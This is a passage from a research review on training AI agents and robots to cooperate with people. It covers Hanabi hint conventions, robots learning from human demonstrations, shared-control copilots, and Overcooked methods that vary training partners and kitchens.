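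The study also confirmed that scores poorly predict which agents people prefer. Participants earned more money for higher scores, yet the average score explained only about 12% of the variation in their ratings (r = 0.35). Excluding one agent, which moved at random and was bad by any measure, reduced this to 4% (r = 0.20). How well the remaining agents played with unrelated artificial agents did not significantly predict their ratings.

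Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button whenever a move by their partner looked questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the presses were for cards the agent should have known were unplayable. Such moves made up only about 1% of the agents' moves in games with one another. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded cards it knew were playable would lower its rating by 9 points out of 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

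SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings in the larger study, which complicates the strong preference for SmartBot found in 2021. Experienced players made up about two-thirds of the 2021 sample, so that preference may have been mainly theirs.

Neither study had people play with another person, so it is hard to tell how good the best ratings are. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a trial in which 94 people played two games with another person and two with each of two artificial agents.

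### How much people read into a hint

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much players gain from information beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If these leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them are playable, the probability of failure is five in eight, or 62.5%. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually fail.

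In pairs of people, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. These players often passed over the card that looked safest on the literal evidence. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card they chose failed 5.3%. The games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap.

Fukushima and colleagues also analysed about 2,000 older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and the third, called Outer, did not. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had an average 38–41% chance of failing, judging by literal information alone. With the most readable agent, 14.4% of these plays failed, compared with 34.4% with Outer. People seem to have read intentions into Outer's hints that weren't there, the same mistake a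 goal-inferring agent makes when it interprets a person as if they were its training partner. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the other agents also appeared in comparisons between games by the same person.

A positive gap doesn't prove that players share a convention, because the receiver also does better than the literal content predicts when a partner simply hints at playable cards. With off-belief agents, though, the gap rises steadily, as expected, from 1.6 points at level 1, where agents train to ignore hidden meanings, to 21.7 at level 5.

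In a follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), people did no better than level 2 agents on the conventions that both use. People also relied on conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did. If people reason about hints only to about level 2, an agent should gain little from reasoning much further. The earlier scores with the human clone fit this, rising by 2.5 points from level 1 to level 2 but by only 0.7 over the next two levels.

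## Robots shown a task by a person

In the fruit game and Hanabi, people and agents act through the same pieces or cards. A robot that learns by watching a person may see a human hand after training with a gripper, and real camera images after training with simulated ones. Robot studies often make these changes while also replacing the artificial demonstrator with a person, which makes the results hard to interpret.

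A robot that learned to infer goals by watching a planner move a simulated arm may fail to do so when a person puts a real mug on a real shelf by hand. The person may have taken a route that the planner never would, the hand may have hidden the mug from the camera, or the real mug may look different from simulated ones. Only the unfamiliar route comes from the person's behavior. Researchers can isolate that cause by having the person steer the same simulated arm.

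A robot trained in simulation can fail on real images even when no person is demonstrating the task. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's controller in a simulated copy of its workspace. The arm did not succeed in preliminary trials with real cameras. The researchers then ran the same controller in the simulator and replayed the resulting motions on the real arm, with the objects in matching positions. All 80 replays worked, so the earlier failures probably came from the controller's visual input. The researchers suspect that the simulated appearance of the arm and a plate contributed.

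### From artificial demonstrations to human videos

One-shot imitation means performing a new task after a single demonstration. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to do this using artificial demonstrations of tasks that included block stacking. At each step, the network compares the current arrangement of blocks with every moment of the demonstration to find the matching stage. From that stage it infers which block to pick up and which block to put it on, then passes their positions to the part of the network that moves the arm.

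In principle, this design makes the demonstrator's pace unimportant, because a slow demonstration contains more moments that match the same stage. But the network learns to match stages from artificial demonstrations. If a person picks up a block, puts it back and chooses another, the network may not have learned which block to treat as the intended one.

Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, trained a robot using videos of people doing each task by hand and demonstrations in which someone operated the robot remotely. Each round of training makes a small adjustment to the network's weights based on a human video. It then compares the adjusted network's predictions with the robot's actions in a demonstration of the same task, and changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. After training,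 the robot can adjust its weights from a single human video of a new task, whereas the fruit-game helper's weights stay fixed.

Adjusting the weights normally requires an error to reduce, but a human video contains no robot actions to calculate one from. Yu and colleagues solved this by training a second component that produces an error signal from the network's own activity. It processes several frames together, since a single frame rarely shows whether a hand is about to push a cup or pick it up. The program trains this component by the same test of whether the adjusted network predicts the robot's actions correctly.

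Two kinds of robot arm learned to place, push and pick up new objects after one video each. Yu and colleagues also report success with people and backgrounds that were not in the training videos. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to interpret the movements of a human hand that looks nothing like its own gripper. But because the demonstrators in training were human, the experiment tests whether the robot can go from some people to others, and isn't evidence about the transfer gap.

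The method also needs a lot of human work, because people have to record both kinds of demonstration for every training task. According to *X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), later systems that take a video as their prompt, such as BC-Z and Vid2Robot, typically need either paired recordings of people and robots or an automatic way to align unpaired ones, and they still need people to operate the robot remotely to teach it low-level control.

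### Instant Policy and its random demonstrations

In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) went back to artificial demonstrations, but made them as varied as possible and gave them no sensible purpose. They reasoned that a network which learns a new task from its prompt doesn't need to store any particular task in its weights. It only needs to learn how to follow whatever demonstrations it is given, so the training demonstrations can be arbitrary as long as those in each set are consistent with one another.

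A program generates these pseudo-demonstrations in a simulator. It takes objects from a large library of 3D shapes and picks random points on or near them for the gripper to visit in order. It moves the gripper from point to point, sometimes attaching an object to the gripper to imitate a grasp. One pseudo-task might be to approach the left side of a bottle, close the gripper, move to a point above a bowl and open the gripper. The program then moves the bottle, bowl and gripper to new positions and generates another trajectory through the same points relative to the objects.

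The motions don't have to be physically possible, because the real demonstrations at test time will show the robot which grasps work. Vosylius and Johns biased the random choice of points toward those that resemble grasping or pick-and-place, so that the network would learn these skills efficiently.

In each training example, the network is given all but one of a set of demonstrations and predicts the gripper's movements in the remaining one. Its input is 3D shapes instead of pictures. For each moment, it builds a graph in which some nodes represent points on the objects, six represent the gripper, and the connections store their relative positions. Other connections link the gripper's positions through time and link every demonstration to the present situation. Possible future positions of the gripper are also nodes in the graph. They start in random places, and the network shifts them repeatedly,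 a process called diffusion, until they form a plausible continuation of what the demonstrations showed. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the robot can act as soon as it has been given one or two demonstrations.

Vosylius and Johns report that the robot learned everyday tasks in simulation and in reality, that it succeeded more often than rival methods trained on the same data, and that it improved as they generated more data. In a further experiment, it worked from demonstrations by a human hand. A network trained entirely on purposeless motion can therefore use purposeful demonstrations. The experiment with the hand changes both the demonstrator and the body, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would give the robot demonstrations by a planner and by a person, both using the same gripper on the same tasks.

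Vosylius and Johns argue that with enough randomness, the generated trajectories would in theory cover every task the robot might meet. The same argument could apply to style, since random trajectories take routes that no efficient planner would. But covering a behaviour in training does not ensure that the network will interpret it correctly. Every point in a pseudo-task is part of the task, so training does little to teach the network that some movements are incidental. If a person carries a mug to the wrong shelf, hesitates and then puts it on the right one, the robot may treat the wrong shelf as a required stop. A second demonstration without the detour might help, because only the right shelf would appear in both.

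Copying the detour would do less damage here than misreading it would in the fruit game. The robot would waste a few seconds but still put the mug on the right shelf, whereas a helper that commits to a goal halfway through the demonstration would already be making room on the wrong one. Robots that reproduce a whole demonstration can tolerate some human habits that would mislead a goal-inferring helper, so their success is weaker evidence about such helpers.

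### How a person's motion differs from a script's

Kingetsu and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison of scripted and human motion as training data, keeping the robot arm, the simulator and the tasks the same. Their study doesn't test how well a robot infers a demonstrator's goal, because the robot is given its goal in a written instruction and never watches anyone.

Researchers fine-tuned two versions of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. One version learned from 50 demonstrations per task by people who operated the simulated arm remotely. The other learned from 50 demonstrations per task generated by a script. The script chose a grasp with the help of a separate network, then moved the arm through a series of points to approach, grasp, lift and place the object. When an attempt failed, a language model examined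 the log and images and revised the plan. Only successful attempts went into the training data.

The version trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 97.7% of trials, and the version trained on the script in 56.7%. The researchers then measured how the two sets of motions differed in one group of ten tasks. They slowed the script's movements and rotations to the speeds measured in people, and trained a third version on the slowed motions.

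| Typical demonstration | Script | Script with human speed limits | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames at or near the maximum command | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Jerkiness | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Length in steps | 124 | 153 | 123 |
| Variety within a task | 0.199 | – | 0.200 |
| Success after training on these demonstrations | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

The scripted and human demonstrations took about the same time and varied about as much from one attempt to the next. The scripted ones were much jerkier, and jerkiness alone was enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly. Removing much of this jerkiness closed only 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap, so it appears to explain only a small part of the poor results.

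When Kingetsu and colleagues trained the script-trained version further with reinforcement learning, its success rate on these ten tasks rose to 96.2%. Its motion stayed as abrupt as before, with 13.3% of frames at or near the maximum command. The robot didn't need smooth, humanlike motion to succeed, so the human demonstrations must have helped in some other way. The researchers suggest that the shape of the path and the choice of grasp may explain the benefit. In another group of tasks, most of the gap came from three box-shaped objects that didn't suit the script's usual grasp from above.

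This matters for designers of scripted partners because a script can match people on duration and variety but still differ from them in an important way. However, the 41-point difference is not an estimate of the transfer gap, because a robot trained on a script's motions has to reproduce them, including the errors, whereas an agent that watches a person only has to recognise the person's goal. An awkward grasp can make the robot's attempt fail, but the agent can still use it to infer which box the person wants.

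### Keeping only what the object does

Another approach removes the person's style before the robot learns anything. If someone lifts a plate into a dishrack, software can track the plate and ignore most of what the person did to move it. The robot then practises in simulation until it can move a plate the same way with its own hand.

*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Human2Sim2Robot, which starts from one video with depth information. Existing vision programs extract the object's position and orientation in every frame, and the hand's pose shortly before the object starts to move. In the simulator, the robot starts each attempt with its hand in roughly that pose and earns more reward the closer the object stays to its path in the video. The reward at each moment is e^(−αd),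 where d is the distance between the object's actual and desired poses and α sets how quickly the reward falls. The robot does not have to copy the person's finger movements to earn this reward.

This freedom mattered for a plate that lay flat on the table. The person lifted its edge with the ring and little fingers before grasping it. The robot, whose hand was much larger, learned to tip the plate up with its ring finger and grip it between two other fingers.

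The researchers also used this task in simulation to test how much of the demonstration the robot needed. When they rewarded the robot only for bringing the plate close to its final position, it kept trying to lift the plate directly and got stuck, because the plate had to be tipped against a wall first. Rewarding it for matching the plate's path was enough, and adding a reward for following the person's hand throughout slowed learning without improving the final result. This is only one task, though, and the final position alone might be enough for an object that is easy to pick up.

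X-Sim, a system by Dan and colleagues, uses no information about the hand and lets people move and grip objects however they like. It reduces the object's path to a series of waypoints and gives the robot the next waypoint once the previous one is reached. After the robot has learned the task in simulation, a second network learns to do it from camera images alone.

*Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) describes Real2Gen, a system that generates 3D models of the objects in a video of a person doing a task. A scripted expert then demonstrates the task with those models in simulation. For tasks such as putting a sponge on a tray, the expert ignores the path in the video and places the sponge in the middle of the tray, so the person's demonstration serves as a specification for the scripted one.

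| System | What it keeps from the video | What each new task requires | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human2Sim2Robot (Lum and colleagues) | The object's timed path and one hand pose | 5–24 hours of training on one graphics processor, plus about two minutes to scan a new object and 5–10 minutes to process the video | Beat a replay of the person's hand movements, adjusted to the object's position, by 55% |
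| X-Sim (Dan and colleagues) | Waypoints on the objects' paths | Scans of up to two minutes for a new setting and one minute per object, reinforcement learning, then 500 simulated demonstrations | 30% more task progress on average than the methods it was compared with |
| Real2Gen (Heppert and colleagues) | The object's path, or only which object goes on which | Five generated models per object and 800 simulated demonstrations | 21–64% success, depending on the task and layout |

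All three systems can ignore a person's exact finger movements, but they differ in which other parts of the person's style they discard. Human2Sim2Robot starts timing the demonstration around when the object first moves faster than 5 cm per second, so it drops most hesitation before that point. It then compares the object's position with the video moment by moment, so if the person pauses with the plate in the air, the robot earns the most reward by pausing too. X-Sim discards this pause because its waypoints have no fixed times, but it keeps the route. On the tray tasks, Real2Gen discards both the pause and the route.

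Discarding style is risky because a detour can be part of how the task works. A system that records only the destination would leave out tipping the plate against the wall, even though the task depends on it. But a person might also carry a plate around a kettle that won't be there tomorrow, and a system that records the path would keep that unnecessary detour. The video alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so each system is built on the assumption that the person intended either the object's path or its destination. All three may also learn a person's mistakes, such as putting the sponge on the wrong tray.

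The comparisons in these studies are better evidence of how differences in bodies and camera images affect copying than of how well robots infer goals. Dan and colleagues tested two methods for copying the hand. One trained on videos in which a black mask covered the person's hand, and it rarely got beyond approaching the object because the human and robot scenes still looked too different. The other ignored appearance and moved the gripper along the path of the hand. It did well in a kitchen, where the person and the robot could perform the tasks in similar ways, but failed on a table where the robot couldn't physically follow the hand. The same person can therefore be easy to copy in one setting and nearly impossible to copy in another, even if their intention is equally clear in both.

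Object tracking causes a separate problem. On a task where the robot pushed one letter into line with another, X-Sim achieved 83.3% of the possible progress and Human2Sim2Robot 43.3%. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to Human2Sim2Robot's need to track the object while it acts, since small tracking errors can put it in situations it never trained for. Both systems learn from a human video, so the gap doesn't come from replacing an artificial demonstrator with a person.

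Real2Gen's results are weaker, although its test was harder in one respect because it had to handle objects it had never seen. In simulation, it succeeded in 37.5% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a method that transfers the object's path directly to the new scene. On the real robot, it succeeded in 64% of trials with the sponge in easy layouts but only 30% in hard ones. In its most common failure, it had the right goal but missed the sponge by a few centimetres because the depth camera becomes inaccurate at close range.

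Once trained, these robots don't need to observe a person, because video-analysis software has already turned the demonstration into a path or a destination, and the robot then carries out that one task. This avoids the mismatch between training partners and people, but every new task requires another round of training. Hours of training may be acceptable for a job that a robot will repeat all year, but not for a helper that has to work out which table someone is setting in time to help. Instant Policy, which needs no further training, is much closer to what such a helper would have to do.

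### Sharing the controls with a pilot

Shared control avoids the change of body. A person and an artificial copilot steer the same vehicle, and the copilot must infer from the person's joystick inputs where the person wants to go. If the copilot trained with simulated pilots in the same simulator, switching to a real pilot changes only who chooses the inputs.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy and colleagues (2018) built such a copilot for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game in which Hong and colleagues studied systematic human errors. Only the pilot can see the two flags that mark the landing site. The copilot receives the state of the game and the pilot's current input, and chooses the action that the spacecraft carries out. Reddy and colleagues tested it with simulated pilots before real ones, partly because "simulated pilots do not run out of patience". They note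 that a pilot's past inputs also reveal the pilot's intentions, and that a network with memory could use those inputs.

In Reddy and colleagues' setup, a pilot's joystick input could be an attempt at the best action or a signal of the site's direction. These can conflict when a spacecraft is drifting too fast towards a site on its left. It needs to brake by thrusting right, so a push to the left correctly signals the site's direction but is the wrong action. A copilot trained with pilots who follow one convention could misread a person who follows the other. The researchers also found that the effect of the copilot's tolerance, a setting that controls how readily it overrides the pilot, depended on which simulated pilot was flying. A setting that works well with simulated pilots may therefore not suit a person.

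Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, tested a copilot that had trained with a simulated pilot made by imitation learning. Human pilots flying with it succeeded 90% of the time on average. Participants didn't know whether they had the real copilot or a placebo, and all of them rated the real copilot more favourably in the landing task.

Participants also used the copilot to fly to a random point in the air. The results were similar, even though the copilot had trained on landing and had no information about which task a person was doing. This suggests that it helped largely without knowing the goal, since a steady spacecraft is useful wherever the person wants to go. *AvE* (2020) deliberately rewards a copilot for keeping the spacecraft easy for the pilot to control, which raised the share of successful landings with almost all the simulated pilots tested.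 Shared control can therefore produce excellent results with real people even when the copilot infers very little about their goals.

The goal matters more when landing a drone on one of several platforms, because an assistant that guides the drone down has to choose a platform. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) describes two earlier studies by its authors in which an assistant inferred the choice from the pilot's actions. In the first, 33 people tested the assistant in simulation. For the second, the researchers extended their simulated user to include how pilots move their thumbs on a joystick, and made the landing task more complex. This study had 28 people and a physical drone, and the success rate rose from 51.4% without the assistant to 98.2% with it.

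This is the strongest live result here for an assistant trained with simulated users, and it held up when the task moved from simulation to reality. If only landings on the platform the pilot wanted counted as successful, the assistant caused a landing on the wrong platform in at most 1.8% of attempts. The fruit-game helpers collected only the wrong fruit in 12% of games.

But the drone assistant had an easier problem. It had only a few platforms to choose from, and it could rule out more of them from the drone's position as the drone came closer. A pilot who felt the drone drifting towards the wrong platform could also push the other way, giving the assistant more evidence before it was too late, whereas the fruit-game helper lost a point as soon as it touched the wrong fruit. Much of the improvement must also have come from better flying, since the pilots knew which platform they wanted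 and still failed almost half the time alone. It is uncertain how much the simulated thumb movements contributed, because the researchers changed the task and the setting along with the simulated user.

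## More varied training partners and environments

The drone assistant's designers prepared it for people by making their simulated user more detailed. Overcooked researchers have mostly instead trained an agent with many artificial partners that behave differently from one another, hoping that a new person will resemble at least some of them.

Most of these methods draw a partner from a population for each game and train the agent for

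the highest average of J(agent, partner) over all partners in the population,

where J is the pair's expected score. The partners' weights stay fixed, so the agent has to adjust to them. If the agent has a memory, this is a kind of meta-training in which the partner changes between episodes and the goal stays the same. What the agent learns to adjust to depends on how the partners differ, and researchers have designed populations around different suspected causes of failure with people.

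### Partners who are still learning

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play to prepare agents for people with different levels of skill. They trained 32 networks separately by self-play and saved a copy of each before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. These 96 copies served as the agent's training partners. Separately trained networks can settle on different conventions, such as which way to step aside, while the three copies of each network differ in skill. Saving the earlier copies requires no extra training.

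The agent needed to train with the earlier, less skilled copies to perform well. With a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game if the agent had trained with these copies and 4.7 if it had not. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. Adding partners with different network designs did not improve the results further.

In the live trial, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games in a random sequence of kitchens and partners. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Participants delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a clone of human players (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it to all three. The comparison disadvantaged the clone-trained agent, though, because its clone had learned from half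 of a set of only five recorded games per kitchen.

Strouse and colleagues also found that people rarely moved. Untrained networks often stand still too, but the skilled partners that agents meet in ordinary self-play seldom do. Training with untrained networks could also benefit a goal-inferring helper. If its partners often stand still because they haven't learned the task, the helper has less reason to treat stillness as a message.

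Such a population might also teach a helper to wait for more evidence, as the invented numbers from the earlier fruit game illustrate. Suppose half of the training partners step towards the right fruit 95% of the time, and the other half, who are still learning, do so 70% of the time. After a first step towards a lemon, the helper is only 82.5% sure that its partner wants lemons, so if it needs to be 95% sure, it keeps watching. With a person who steps the right way 70% of the time, it chooses the wrong fruit in about 6% of episodes, compared with 30% for the helper trained only with precise partners. However, it usually waits for three steps with a precise partner when one would be enough.

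The same helper's error rate rises from 60% to about 80% with the shopper who takes 60% of their steps towards the wrong fruit. Training with half-trained partners therefore prepares a helper for occasional mistakes but not for habitual ones.

### Partners with incompatible conventions

Fictitious Co-Play leaves conventions to chance, and separately trained networks can all settle on the same one. Zhao and colleagues' Maximum Entropy Population-based training, or MEP, rewards the partners for differing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write its objective for the partners as

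the average of Σ γᵗ × (rₜ + α × H(π̄(· | sₜ))), summed over the steps t of a game.

Here rₜ is the reward for cooking, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. π̄(· | sₜ) is the population's average probability of each action in the current situation, and H is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Partners therefore get a larger bonus in situations where the population's choices are more varied, and α scales that bonus.

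Suppose two partners can each turn left or right at a junction. If both always turn left, the entropy of their average behavior is zero and they earn no bonus. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, the average is 50–50 and the entropy is one bit, the maximum for two options. But two partners who each toss a coin have the same average, so they earn the same bonus even though neither follows a convention that an agent could learn.

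*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses a measure that corrects for this by subtracting the partners' own average entropy. The two partners with opposite habits still score one bit, while the two coin-tossers score zero. Across five kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play populations of eight partners averaged 0.31 on this measure, and MEP populations of the same size averaged 0.34. In one kitchen, however, two of the MEP partners were nearly identical (0.005).

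The most varied population, at 0.43, came from CoMeDi (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023). *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes how CoMeDi adds partners that score as badly as possible with the existing ones. For example, if the first partner goes clockwise round a circular kitchen, a second that goes anticlockwise will work well with a copy of itself but keep bumping into the first.

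A partner rewarded for scoring badly with others could learn to recognise a stranger and stop cooking. CoMeDi counters this with mixed play, in which some practice starts from situations that mismatched pairs have produced, and the partner then has to do as well as it can with a copy of itself. It can't treat an unfamiliar situation as a signal to sabotage the game, so low scores with other partners should come from real differences in how they play.

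### Partners with preferences of their own

People may also want something besides the official score. One cook might dislike carrying plates, and another might insist on the pot nearest the door. Chao Yu and colleagues introduced Hidden-Utility Self-Play in 2023 to train agents for such partners. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, summarise it as modelling human biases as hidden reward functions. For example, a partner with a hidden reward for using one pot will keep using it even when the other is closer.

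This is closer to goal inference than varying skill or conventions, because the agent has to infer a preference it isn't told. It is still easier than the fruit game, because an agent rewarded only for soup has to work around its partner's preference for a particular pot but gains nothing by satisfying it.

Training with biased partners could prepare a helper for the shopper's habit of inspecting the alternative fruit. A private bonus for inspecting that fruit would give artificial partners the same habit. Suppose half of a helper's training partners have this habit and the other half are precise. The helper then watches a person take 12 steps towards plums and 8 towards lemons. A precise partner would almost never wander that much, so the helper infers that it is watching a shopper and gives lemons a probability of about 84%. The helper trained only with precise partners was 99.999% sure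 of plums.

The correction works because some partners in the population have the right habit. If the other half of the partners slipped 30% of the time instead, the same 20 steps would make the helper 97% sure of plums. Designers who use no human data have to guess which habits people have.

### Blocking parts of the kitchen

State-Blocked Coordination, which Kang and colleagues introduced, produces habitual detours without anyone having to specify a preference. During training, a program picks a situation from earlier play and penalises the partner for entering it. The partner's reward becomes

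r − α if the next state is blocked, and r otherwise.

The penalty also applies near the blocked state and shrinks with distance. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it learns another way to do it, such as going round the far side of a counter. The agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, and it never learns which state is blocked. The program gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, to keep the partners competent.

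The blocked partners accounted for much of the benefit. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, separately trained agents scored 168 together. They scored 38 when trained without the blocked partners and 69 when trained only with them.

Kang and colleagues then tested seven methods with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each of five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. The new agent scored highest in every kitchen, both with a human proxy and with people. Scores were generally lower with people than with artificial partners, which the researchers attribute to differences in experience with the game.

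| Training method | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.4 |
| MEP | 2.1 |
| E3T | 2.6 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 2.9 |

E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training, 2023) trains an agent with a copy of itself that makes some of its moves at random, 30% of them in Kang and colleagues' version. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next move. State-Blocked Coordination uses both techniques too, so most of its advantage over self-play was already available from E3T. The blocked states may have added only about 0.3 deliveries per game.

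Kang and colleagues also found that people had the fewest collisions per delivery with the new agent and gave it the highest ratings for coordinating well as a team. The ratings are more convincing, because an agent that delivers more soup gets a lower collision figure even if it bumps into people just as often.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen layout rather than the training partner. Their agent trains by ordinary self-play, with copies of itself, across a huge range of layouts from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable ones.

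Jha and colleagues argue that agents trained in many different kitchens learn general norms of cooperation, which also work with new partners. In a single kitchen, two copies of an agent can learn a fixed routine, such as "the red cook goes up and the blue cook goes down". If the layout changes from game to game, this routine is useless and the agent needs a rule that takes account of where things are and what the other cook is doing.

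They first tested the idea in a small game in which two players must occupy different target squares. An agent trained on randomly placed targets was tested on a new layout with separately trained partners and scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 for perfect coordination. They then moved to Overcooked, where Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. A person whose home differs from the training kitchen could expect little help from those agents, however varied their training partners had been.

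For the live trial, Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play 200-step games in two of the standard kitchens, with 40 people in each. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained in these kitchens, while the agent trained on varied kitchens had never seen them. E3T scored highest with people, but the agent trained on varied kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001). Participants rated the agents trained on varied kitchens best, and the version without further training in the test kitchen collided with its human partners least.

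Jha and colleagues suggest that this agent avoided collisions because it had learned a norm of getting out of people's way. They also think that adapting to people who play badly can lower its score. Both explanations are plausible, but an agent can step aside for everyone without working out where anyone is going, so good ratings for adaptability are weak evidence that it understood its partner.

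### Whether varied kitchens are enough

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, concluded that varied environments alone are not enough. It introduced Cross-Environment Co-Play, which trains an agent in two stages. In the first, several networks train separately by self-play across many generated kitchens, and the researchers save early, middle and late copies of each. In the second, a new agent trains with these frozen copies as partners, again across many kitchens.

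The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own chosen action, with a penalty of

−log P(next state | memory, own action).

If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, the agent must anticipate this to predict the next state correctly. The prediction task therefore encourages the agent to keep track of its partner, much as the attention loss did for the agent that followed coloured spheres. Without the prediction task, the agents scored clearly lower with separately trained partners.

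The best evidence that partners still matter comes from a foraging game on a grid, in which two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goal locations and stay there. The researchers tested each agent with familiar and new partners and locations. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the locations were new. The agent trained by self-play across many locations handled new ones well, but its score fell with new partners. When the partners and locations were both new, it scored about half as much as the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent.

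Varying the environment removes conventions that depend on particular places, but not those that can be stated as general rules. For example, "meet at the upper goal" works wherever the two goals are, as long as both players follow it. Another pair could just as easily learn "meet at the lower goal". Both copies of the agent see the same new layout, so nothing in training stops them from sharing such a rule. Other-Play would prevent this by relabelling the game separately for each player.

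Agents trained across many kitchen layouts still formed rules about which way to move. In one corner of a circular kitchen, some of the networks saved for Cross-Environment Co-Play preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Jha and colleagues showed that training with one kind of partner in varied kitchens can work better than training with varied partners in one kitchen, which leaves open whether varied partners also help once the kitchens vary. According to the later paper, Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety but could not get good results with standard networks. Whether varied environments are enough probably depends on how many choices the task leaves open once both players have seen the layout, and the foraging game always leaves an important one open.

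The live trial included 73 people, aged 19 to 72, each assigned to one of two kitchens. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent and the agent from Jha and colleagues' method had never trained in either kitchen, while the other four had. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five agents, and people found it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

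This is a strong result for combining the two kinds of variety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners. Compared with Jha and colleagues' agent, the new one had both varied partners and the prediction task, and people never played with a version that had only one of these. The trial also left out E3T, which scored highest in Jha and colleagues' trial in the same two kitchens.

### Whether the variety is the kind people show

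More measured diversity among training partners did not lead to better results with people in this trial. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43 on the diversity measure. Cross-Environment Co-Play's partners scored only 0.30, yet the agent trained with them did better. The measure compares what partners do in the same situation, so it weights pointless and important differences equally. It also misses differences between kitchens, because the researchers calculated it separately for each kitchen.

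Teiletche and colleagues argue that the partners in a training population can move differently yet share a single strategy. For example, two cooks may take different routes through a kitchen while both only carry onions. An agent trained with them learns to step around each of them but never has to fetch an onion itself.

Teiletche and colleagues saw something similar when they reproduced earlier methods. Their self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations consisted mostly of partners who fetched onions. The resulting agents never fetched onions with new partners, so a pair could score nothing if the new partner preferred another job. The CoMeDi agent had the opposite problem, and 68% of the subtasks it completed were putting onions in pots.

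In PopGen, a language model writes many short descriptions of strategies, such as a cook who specialises in filling pots, and selects the best ones. It then turns each into a program that can play the game. A second model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and an advisor model suggests corrections. An agent trained with PopGen partners divided its work fairly evenly among filling pots, starting them, collecting soup and serving it, and switched jobs to suit its partner.

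With its worst new partner in Overcooked, the PopGen agent averaged 31 points, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for MEP and 0 for Fictitious Co-Play. But scores varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 45 points, so a designer could easily get an agent that still failed with some partners.

The test may also favour PopGen, because all the new partners were scripts that researchers had written to represent distinct strategies, and PopGen trains its agents with scripts of the same kind. No people took part, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a human study is still needed. Real players might switch jobs every few seconds or have no settled strategy, though a language model's idea of a distinctive cook may match what people notice about one another.

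There is some evidence that differences among training partners correspond to differences among people. Cross-Environment Co-Play trained a simple classifier to tell, from the agent's memory, whether its partner was a copy from early, middle or late in training, then applied it while the agent played with people. The people classified as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship was loose. Half-trained networks therefore seem to resemble inexperienced people in at least some ways that the agent can detect. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the biases or strategies that designers choose for artificial partners.

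### Reading the scores

New methods usually come out on top in the trials that introduce them.

| Trial | People | Kitchens | Length of each game | Highest score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | 300 steps (one minute) | Fictitious Co-Play (own method) |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 2 | 200 steps | E3T |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 60 seconds | State-Blocked Coordination (own method) |
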